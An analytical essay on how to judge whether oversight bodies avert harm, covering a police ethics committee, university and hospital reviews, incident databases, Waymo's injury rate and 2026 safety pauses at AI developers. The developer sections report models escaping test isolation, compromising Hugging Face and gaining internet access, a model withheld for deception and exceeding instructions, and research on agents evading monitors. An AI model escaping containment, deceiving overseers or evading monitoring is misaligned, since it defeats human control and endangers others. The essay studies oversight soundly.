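Marion Oswald, the lead author, has chaired the committee since it began, and the commissioner's office helped recruit the interviewees. The study's praise for the committee therefore deserves somewhat less weight, and its criticisms deserve more because they go against Oswald's interest.

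The committee's clearest success involved Most Serious Violence, a national project to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. One police interviewee recalled offering the committee a "fifty four percent prediction" and being told repeatedly that this was not good enough. The developers shelved the project, partly because of the committee's concerns. The code later turned out to contain an error, and the true figure was much lower.

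The committee was right to object, but it did not find the error. It rejected the model because the reported performance was poor, even though the error had greatly inflated it. If the same error had produced a figure of 90 percent, the committee might well have advised approval. A board that relies on developers' own test results can catch a model with poor results, but it has little protection against errors in the testing itself.

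The second example is a model that estimates how likely a known offender is to move on to high-harm crime. The committee worried about the model's use of stop-and-search records, which reflect whom officers choose to stop. The data science team removed the records of searches that had found nothing, and the change is recorded in the briefing papers. A police interviewee said removing such data had not made the model less accurate. This is good evidence of adoption, because the documents match what people remembered. To find out whether the change protected anyone, an evaluator would have to run both versions on the same people and compare whom each wrongly flagged.

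People remember another change to the same model differently. One committee member said the team had restricted the data to people who had been charged because the committee advised it. Someone on the police side said the restriction had seemed slightly more ethical at the time, and didn't credit the committee. The papers suggest that the model had never included people who were only suspects. In 2022 an internal evaluation recommended adding data on suspects, and the committee and the team were still discussing this in June 2024.

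### What happened after approval

The offender model also shows how a committee can lose track of a tool. An internal evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022 gave these results:

- **Accuracy**, the share of all predictions that were right: 92 percent.
- **Sensitivity**, the share of people who went on to high-harm crime whom the model flagged: 75 percent.
- **Specificity**, the share of everyone else whom it correctly left alone: 93 percent.
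- **Precision**, the share of flagged people who did go on to high-harm crime: 38 percent.

These figures imply that about 5 percent of the offenders went on to commit high-harm crimes. Out of 1,000 offenders, the model would flag about 107, of whom 41 would go on to commit such crimes and 66 would not. The model's accuracy of 92 percent is high only because high-harm crime was rare, and a model that flagged nobody would have been about 95 percent accurate.

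Precision had dropped since the first tests, while the other three figures had hardly changed. The committee received the evaluation in November 2022, but the minutes of that meeting and later ones record no comment on the drop, according to Oswald and colleagues. Minutes are not a full transcript, so somebody may have raised it. The same evaluation found that officers made little use of the predictions, so the false alarms may have affected few people. The data science team later rebuilt the model and improved its precision, at least at first.

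No rule determines when a tool already in use must return to the committee. The committee's terms of reference allow it to advise on such a tool's results, but in practice it gets updates only occasionally or when it asks. One member said the committee never really goes back to check whether a tool it approved has targeted the wrong people.

No public document systematically records whether the police followed the committee's advice on each project. The committee keeps a tracker, which members described as imperfect. One saw a "tiny chance" that some projects were going ahead without anyone telling the committee. Another believed the committee was making a difference but could not see it. Oswald and colleagues recommend recording what effect the advice had and setting dates or other triggers for tools to return to the committee.

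Even a perfect tracker would miss some of the committee's influence, such as deterrence. A member of the data science team described this firsthand, saying that when officers propose a project, the team warns them how the committee is likely to react.

Deterrence can also stop useful tools. A senior police interviewee complained that some finished tools were not in use because staff were waiting for permission, although the committee has no power to give or refuse it. Another said that committee members paid more attention to privacy and discrimination than to the harm a tool might prevent. If one of the delayed tools would have helped officers protect victims of violence, an evaluation of the committee should count the delay as a harm.

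### Self-reported influence at Stanford

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has more leverage than the police committee because a large AI funding programme at the university withholds grants until researchers complete the review. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. At least two academics read each statement, and the panel can ask for a revision before it recommends funding.

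Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the panel's first year, when it reviewed six large grant proposals and 35 small ones. It asked for revisions to all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. The team then surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants. Of those who replied, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design. Among respondents whom the panel had asked to revise, 67 percent said so.

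Researchers from 12 of the 35 projects did not reply. The share of projects influenced would be about 38 percent if none of those 12 had changed, and about 72 percent if all of them had.

The interviews give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made. Two of those changes were significant, including one team's decision to put privacy at the centre of its research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five said it had changed nothing, and one had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

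The survey shows that many researchers believed the review had affected their project, but not that it did. A respondent who ticked "influenced" may have redesigned a study or merely thought harder about it. Respondents also knew that the panel might review their future grants, which gave them a reason to answer favourably, although the interviewers came from outside the panel. A few had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, and might have made the same changes without it. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of anyone's attitudes before the review.

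Self-reports can also understate a board's influence. A team may adopt a suggestion and later remember it as its own idea, which could explain the conflicting memories in the West Midlands.

Comparing documents would be more reliable. In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. An evaluator could take the original proposal and the study as the team ran it, remove the dates, and ask independent experts which version dealt better with those risks. That would show whether the design had improved, though advice from outside the panel could have caused the improvement.

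Some of the changes would do little for safety even if everyone carried them out. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and the panel worried that employers would use them to monitor staff. The panel accepted the researchers' promise to explain the importance of the privacy features in every paper they published, but an employer who later buys a similar product is free to ignore those papers.

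Almost three-quarters of the survey's respondents agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. They were predicting an effect on reputation, and a harmful project can escape criticism because few people hear of it.

### Publishing which recommendations are adopted

Meta's Oversight Board keeps the kind of public record that the West Midlands committee lacks. It issues binding rulings on individual posts and also makes broader recommendations about Meta's rules and systems. Meta may decline these recommendations but must answer them publicly. The board tracks each recommendation and publishes its status, distinguishing changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information from changes that Meta only says it has made.

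This distinction can greatly alter the adoption rate. Suppose a board makes 100 recommendations. The company proves that it has carried out 40, says without proof that it has carried out another 20, reports progress on 15 and declines the remaining 25. The adoption rate could be 40, 60 or 75 percent, depending on what the board counts. If a board publishes only the total, readers cannot tell which of these it is.

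A board can also achieve a high adoption rate by recommending easy changes. A company will more readily clarify the wording on a help page than withdraw a profitable feature. Weighting each recommendation by the harm it was meant to prevent would help, if the board sets the weights before it knows the company's answer.

Adopting a recommendation still doesn't show that the change worked. One of the board's first cases concerned an Instagram post from Brazil about breast cancer symptoms, which Meta's automated system had removed for nudity. The board recommended better detection of text in images so that the system would stop removing such posts. Meta could prove it had adopted the recommendation by showing that it had changed the software, but to prove a benefit, it would have to show that it now wrongly removes a smaller share of health posts without letting through more of the images its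 rules forbid.

### Hospital committees

Hospitals have produced far more designs for AI committees than tests of them. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review updated in March 2026, searched 10,175 records and found 19 governance frameworks. It looked for documents that propose a framework, so it can compare the frameworks' recommendations but not their effects.

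*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* lists recommendations that appear in at least two publications. One is to set up a committee that includes clinicians, data scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patients, and to keep these groups involved once a tool is in use. Agreement between publications is a reasonable way to choose what to try first, but it's poor evidence that a recommendation works, because the writers may all have read the same earlier papers. The commentary *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* cites Duke Health in North Carolina as a working example, with checks at each stage of a tool's life. This shows that a hospital can run such a system, but not that the system makes patients safer.

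*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* comes closer to a test. It examined whether Romanian nurses followed the procedure for using an AI warning system, and compared wards by how many of four governance supports they had. Nurses followed the procedure in 22.2 percent of cases on wards with none of the supports and in 83.3 percent on wards with all four.

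That gap is large, but it became much less certain after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Each additional support was then associated with 1.32 times the odds of following the procedure (95 percent confidence interval 0.77 to 2.24), so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate decrease in the odds to more than a doubling. The audit also measured process, such as whether nurses recorded the tool's name and version. Following a good procedure may protect patients, but testing that would require counting missed deteriorations and false alarms.

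Monitoring after approval is a problem in hospitals and health research too. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, an interview study of health research ethics committees in Tanzania, identified it as one of four main difficulties in overseeing AI studies, along with gaps in training, a shortage of resources and the way committees are organised.

A committee's decision can also determine whether anyone collects good evidence. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital whose ethics committee classed a generative AI project as a practice study, which allowed the hospital to use the tool with live records without a formal clinical trial protocol. This let the developers improve the tool quickly, and the risk may have been low because doctors could choose whether to use it and it did not change who made clinical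 decisions. But a trial protocol would normally have specified a comparison group and the outcomes to measure. A committee that waives the trial could still ask the hospital to introduce the tool on some wards before others and compare errors.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* proposes reviews of AI failures that would fill some of the gaps found in the West Midlands. Each review would end with a corrective action, a named person responsible for it and a plan for following it up. The group conducting the reviews would have the authority to track these actions, including those it assigns to vendors. In the United States, the reviews may qualify for legal protection as patient safety work, which encourages staff to be candid about mistakes. The same protection could make it harder for outsiders to check whether the corrections worked, so it would help if hospitals published totals even if they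 keep individual cases private.

### A claim that paperwork and safety are unrelated

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a synthesis of 130 studies of AI governance, seems to offer the quantitative evidence that the interviews and case studies lack. It reports a "near-zero correlation" between compliance paperwork and objective safety outcomes. If that were a measured result, it would seriously weaken the case for boards that work mainly from documents.

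The correlation claimed in the review does not appear to be a statistical one. Calculating a correlation requires two numbers for each organisation or system, such as a score for its documentation and its rate of harmful incidents. According to the review's methods, two people sorted the findings of very different studies into themes. The review gives no coefficient, sample size or list of paired measurements alongside the claim.

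The review's account of its literature search is also inconsistent. A table lists 589 records from five databases, with 518 left after duplicates were removed. The text says the same search found 4,286 records, with 2,914 left after duplicates were removed and 518 reaching the full-text stage. In one place the review says that 388 of those 518 papers were excluded for ineligible content or publication type, and in another that the same 388 were excluded for low or moderate quality scores.

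A correlation near zero would not rule out a benefit. With 20 organisations, a measured correlation of exactly zero would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.44, which is consistent with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. Organisations with dangerous systems also probably write more safety documents, which could hide a real benefit, just as the ethics boards with the sickest patients see the most deaths even if their reviews prevent some.

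Amin and colleagues have stronger support for their claim that the field has many procedures and few tests of whether these reduce harm. Hadley's interviews and the hospital frameworks fit that description. But the lack of evidence doesn't show that the procedures fail to reduce harm.

### From influence to averted harm

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible, as the violence-prediction project does by showing that a committee with no formal power can help stop a project. One case cannot show how often this happens, because people remember and describe the projects that changed. Interviews are also the best way to discover obstacles that statistics would not reveal. In the West Midlands, for example, police staff often moved to new jobs just as they had come to understand the committee's work, and members without a technical background came to rely on a few experts.

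An evaluator would need several more numbers to calculate the harm averted in even that one case. Suppose the police had a 50 percent chance of using the model if the committee had not objected, and that the model would have wrongly flagged 600 people. If one in ten of them would have suffered a serious intrusion, such as a police raid, the committee spared 30 people on average (0.5 × 600 × 0.1). If the model would also have helped officers prevent four stabbings, the committee's advice led to two more stabbings on average, which someone has to weigh against the 30 intrusions.

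These numbers are all invented, and the result depends heavily on the first. If the developers would soon have found the coding error and dropped the project themselves, the committee prevented almost no harm. Interviewees can say what they think would have happened, but knowing the outcome may bias their answers. A committee could get a better estimate by asking the developers, before advising them, whether they intend to go ahead and how many people the tool will affect.

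## Safety decisions at leading AI developers

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable AI models, announced that they had paused training, cancelled a release or put off building a new model for safety reasons. These companies can stop their own work at once, whereas the West Midlands committee could only advise. The companies also gave dates and reasons for their decisions, which makes it easier to ask what would have happened without them.

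### How a model gets from training to release

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results. Employees then usually use the model before customers do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, the model runs in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Before employees can use it elsewhere, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the company's monitors can detect unsafe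 actions. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models.

Some safeguards depend on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer's own rules call for stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, adds that Astra had to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before more employees could use it.

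Reaching a threshold brings extra safeguards but does not necessarily prevent a model's release, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September shows. When a company reports how many of its models reached a threshold, the public learns about the models' abilities but not whether the safeguards worked.

OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The main claim in a safety case for a training run might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would detect it if it did, and that staff could stop it in time. A reviewer can then check the evidence for each claim.

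The reviewer also has to ask whether the safeguards could all fail together. If three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. But if a shared weakness defeats all of them in 2 percent of attempts, they fail together at least 20 times in 1,000. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to predict than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

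Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI can also change the rules. It said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties such as those under the European Union's AI Act. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks.

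An IRB member with a stake in a study may not take part in reviewing it. At an AI developer, the person who makes the final decision usually has a large stake in the product. That is a reason to want evidence from outside the company, though it does not make the decision wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards reduced to measure their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

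OpenAI responded by pausing much of the work in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet from its research computers. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. EconoTimes reported that California sued the company in November, with the state's attorney general alleging that its agents had escaped from testing environments at least 80 times. If that count is right, the break-in was the worst known case of a recurring problem.

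A review before public release could not have prevented the break-in, because the models carried it out while the company was still testing them. Similarly, an ethics board that reviewed a drug study only before publication could not protect the participants, because they would already have taken the drug.

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored employees' use of advanced models and the largest reinforcement learning runs. It acknowledges that it did not monitor all the other training and testing in which models used tools. It had judged those activities less risky. The break-in is good evidence that the company's oversight had a serious gap and that the people who decided what to monitor had misjudged the danger. It does not establish a failure rate, which would require knowing how many similar evaluations the company had run and how many had gone wrong unnoticed.

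The new monitoring system examines a model's internal activity as the model produces each word or part of a word, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. It alerts the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

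This rule requires staff to stop when they are unsure. It will produce more unnecessary stops than a rule that requires proof of danger, and OpenAI seems to have accepted that. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches. That computing power is easy to measure, as are the days an ethics board takes to review a study. The benefits are harder to measure because they depend on breaches that never happen.

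### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

Within weeks, the monitors had an incident to detect when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company investigated and closed the gap, according to EconoTimes.

To work out what the pause achieved, an evaluator would have to separate its effect from those of two other steps. The monitors detected the breach, and staff could have stopped that one model and corrected the error without pausing anything else. The wider pause prevented harm only if other models might have exploited the same error, or a similar one, before staff fixed it. If 40 other jobs had the same weakness and each had a 5 percent chance of a breach during those days, the pause would have prevented two breaches on average. If staff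 could have corrected the error everywhere within an hour, the pause would have prevented almost none.

OpenAI should be able to estimate this from its own records by counting the other environments that had the error and the problems the investigation found that a quick repair would have missed. It could publish both numbers without telling attackers how the breach worked.

In both July and September, models got out of environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate. In September the monitors caught the model and its access was limited, as one would expect if the changes after July had helped. But these are only two incidents, with different models doing different work, and the second might have stayed small without those changes.

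OpenAI has since added a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. The most advanced research models also stop if the control system becomes unavailable. An evaluator can test a safeguard like this directly by ordering a halt without warning and timing it.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

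What would otherwise have happened is clearer here than in most cases, because the model existed and its launch was weeks away. Unless the company had found another reason to hold it back, customers would have begun using it in October. The harm prevented is then the extra harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done compared with whatever customers used instead, probably GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose customers give such a model ten million tasks a week, and that GPT-6.1 Astra would have overstepped its instructions in 3 of every 10,000, while GPT-6 Astra does so in 1 of every 10,000. The decision then prevented 2,000 incidents a week. Most of them might have been trivial, such as editing the wrong file, and a few might have been very expensive. OpenAI could replace these invented rates with results from its own tests, if the tests resemble what customers do.

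The comparison is harder if customers would have used the two models differently. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the new model was expected to be much better at working without human help. Customers might therefore have given it longer tasks and supervised it less, which would have raised the number of serious errors. They would also have got more work done, and a fair comparison would count the loss of that work against the decision to cancel the model.

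OpenAI may have lost less than it seems by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, because it already had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. According to EconoTimes' summary, OpenAI later said it held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If the successor behaves much better, the decision protected customers from GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, but if it behaves about the same, the decision only delayed those faults by a month or two. Running the same alignment tests on both models would show which happened.

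Keeping a model from customers also does nothing about the risks inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in involved no customers at all.

### Anthropic's delay, and an attempt to measure it

Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January.

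Outsiders cannot tell whether the run would have started in November. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A training schedule written before the decision would be better evidence than either comment.

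Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although other news may have contributed.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is a rare attempt to quantify the effect of a developer's safety decision, and it makes the right comparison, between a future with the delay and one without it.

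On this estimate, the company recovers nearly all of the six weeks, losing only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent. The main assumption is that other research and development continues. If researchers keep improving their methods until January, the run will start with better methods than it would have had in November and can make up much of the delay.

Lifland gives larger figures for another measure. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported. Amodei suggests that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group's median estimates are:

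| Measure | What it postpones | By how long |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
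| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The waits look much more effective partly because they are repeated. The 14-day figures are based on the wait staying in place throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The figures for the longer wait are based on it starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. He warns that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models were enough to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

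Nobody can check the estimate of two to three days directly, because only one of the two futures will happen. It also comes from a group that wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, and it supports the group's case that voluntary delays are too small. But the same model produced the more favourable figures for the waits, and Lifland welcomes the 14-day experiment.

A more important limitation is that the estimate measures only time. Anthropic said the six weeks were for security and alignment work, and the estimate leaves out any benefit from that work. If, for example, the work lowered the chance that someone steals the model's weights from 4 percent to 3 percent, it would remove a quarter of the expected harm from theft, even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. Only work that Anthropic would not otherwise have finished before it mattered counts as a benefit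 of the delay, so the company would have to say what it completed by January and when it had previously planned to complete it.

If the estimate is right and a six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by only a few days, it probably postpones useful ones, such as help with medical research, by about as little. Multiplying each week of delay by the lives a treatment could save, as some critics of ethics boards do, would therefore greatly overstate the harm from this delay.

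### What the published decisions leave out

Companies choose which of their decisions to announce. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. A few well-chosen examples fit both accounts. To decide between them, an evaluator would need a list of every review, including those in which the safety staff objected and the company went ahead.

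AI developers publicise a few dramatic stops without saying how many reviews they held, whereas ethics boards publish how many studies they reviewed but tell the public little about what they stopped.

OpenAI employees can flag a safety incident for possible publication, and any disagreement goes to the Safety Advisory Group. The company therefore decides which failures outsiders learn about, except for those it must report by law. It has published some embarrassing failures, including the September breach, so its reports do more than promote the company. But outsiders cannot tell what share of its failures the reports cover.

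A decision to stop a model may also be a false alarm, which is hard for a company to detect. Customers will probably discover the faults in a wrongly approved model, but they never use a wrongly rejected one, so the company gets no evidence from use that it made a mistake. A company that learns only from its wrong approvals may grow steadily more cautious than it needs to be. It could learn something about its wrong rejections by letting a small group use a rejected model under close supervision and comparing the model's behaviour with the predictions from testing.

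A lack of incidents is just as ambiguous. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That may be true, but a company whose monitors missed such behaviour could sincerely say the same. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor all the testing in which its models used tools, so a lack of recorded incidents there would have shown very little.

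Better monitoring can make a company look worse. Suppose a company's models break the rules 100 times in a year, and its monitors watch 40 percent of the models' activity and catch 80 percent of the violations there. The company records 32 violations. The next year the models break the rules only 60 times, but the monitors watch 95 percent of the activity and catch the same share of the violations they could see, so the company records 46. If the company judged its safety team by recorded violations, it would conclude that safety had declined and would have a reason to monitor less.

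Outside researchers have begun testing developers' monitoring directly, and have found ways for an AI agent to avoid it. Amodei also wants the law to require evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has started working with some. These evaluators could read approvals as well as refusals, and find out what the company had planned before its safety staff objected.

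## Incident reports and harm rates for AI systems

AI developers choose most of what they disclose about their own failures, so outsiders counting the harm AI does rely mainly on news reports. Two public collections gather these reports. Human editors run the AI Incident Database, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies mostly on software.

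### How an event becomes an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Before adding an incident, an editor asks whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system was involved and helped cause it, whether anyone suffered harm or nearly did, and whether the evidence is adequate. The editors do not rule on whether the allegations are true. Articles about the same event, and any later lawsuit over it, count as one incident. The database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

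The rule on near harm matters for judging oversight. The editors count a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. If an oversight body had insisted on the automatic shutdown, the database would therefore usually omit the cases where the shutdown worked.

The OECD monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly have caused harm) and everything else. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to appear as a separate event. A long-running court case could therefore be counted several times.

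The choice of collection can greatly change a count. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching records, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. The AI Incident Database had 12, which the researchers' software estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because a few of the records described whole groups of users or chatbots.

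These collections are more useful for learning how harms happen. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes fault-tree analysis, in which an investigator works back from a harm to the failures that could have produced it. An investigator can do this with a single well-documented incident.

### Why a count can rise

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone records*

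Suppose use of a system doubles, each use becomes 40 percent less likely to cause harm, and journalists cover 15 percent of the harms instead of 10 percent. Recorded incidents then rise by 80 percent (2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8), even though each use is safer.

Stanford's AI Index counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite these counts as evidence of a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the capacity to keep AI safe. But use also grew quickly. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The rise in incidents alone therefore doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use. Dividing incidents by chatbot users would not give a meaningful rate, because many of the incidents involved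 other kinds of AI.

More news coverage could also explain much of the rise. According to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the OECD monitor, reported incidents have increased in number but remained stable as a share of all AI-related news events the monitor detects. That share is not a harm rate either, because the amount of news about AI does not measure how much people use it.

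Researchers can check news-based incident counts directly for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The researchers also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

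Part of this mismatch arises because the two series count different events. Most collisions are too minor to make the news, and the database series seems to have included some crashes outside California and some Teslas under human supervision. The database series might track serious crashes better than collisions in general. Still, anyone using it to judge whether California's regulators were making the cars safer would have been looking at mostly unrelated fluctuations.

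### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell national authorities about serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027, which would also delay the reports on those systems.

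Mengesha and colleagues say that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The Act also does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to the few developers of the largest models. They must generally report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An event like the break-in at Hugging Face would therefore probably count only under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. Companies do not have to publish their reports, but from 2027 the office must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes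 effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

These laws should reduce the dependence on journalists, but they will not produce harm rates unless developers also disclose how much people use each system. An anonymised total cannot show whether companies with stronger oversight bodies had fewer incidents.

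### Waymo's injury rate

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes how many crashes its cars have and how many miles they drive. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in about 182 crashes that injured someone, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had about 1,023 such crashes over the same distance, or 3.77 per million miles. By that estimate, its cars had 841 fewer crashes, a reduction of 82 percent.

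This calculation is possible because federal regulators require the company to report every crash with an alleged injury, and because the cars automatically record miles, a natural unit of exposure. Police reports and state traffic data supply the comparison rate for human drivers. Few other AI systems have all three kinds of data.

The comparison still requires choices about how to calculate the human crash rate. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo adjusts the human rate for where its cars drive. It also raises the human rate because about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

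Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, which makes its cars look safer than they would in a comparison with careful drivers in new cars. However, a study of insurance claims found that Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models. Waymo benefits from a favorable result, but it uses public crash reports and lets outsiders download the data and repeat the analysis. This is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets.

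### Why California still barred the cars from freeways

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of Waymo's cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and another had apparently tried to get round a highway patrol car holding back traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide, having previously allowed it in five of its 13 areas.

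The ban is consistent with the 82 percent figure. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven too few miles for a comparison. The injury rate also doesn't count a car that drives into a construction zone without hurting anyone, though a worker may have been in danger.

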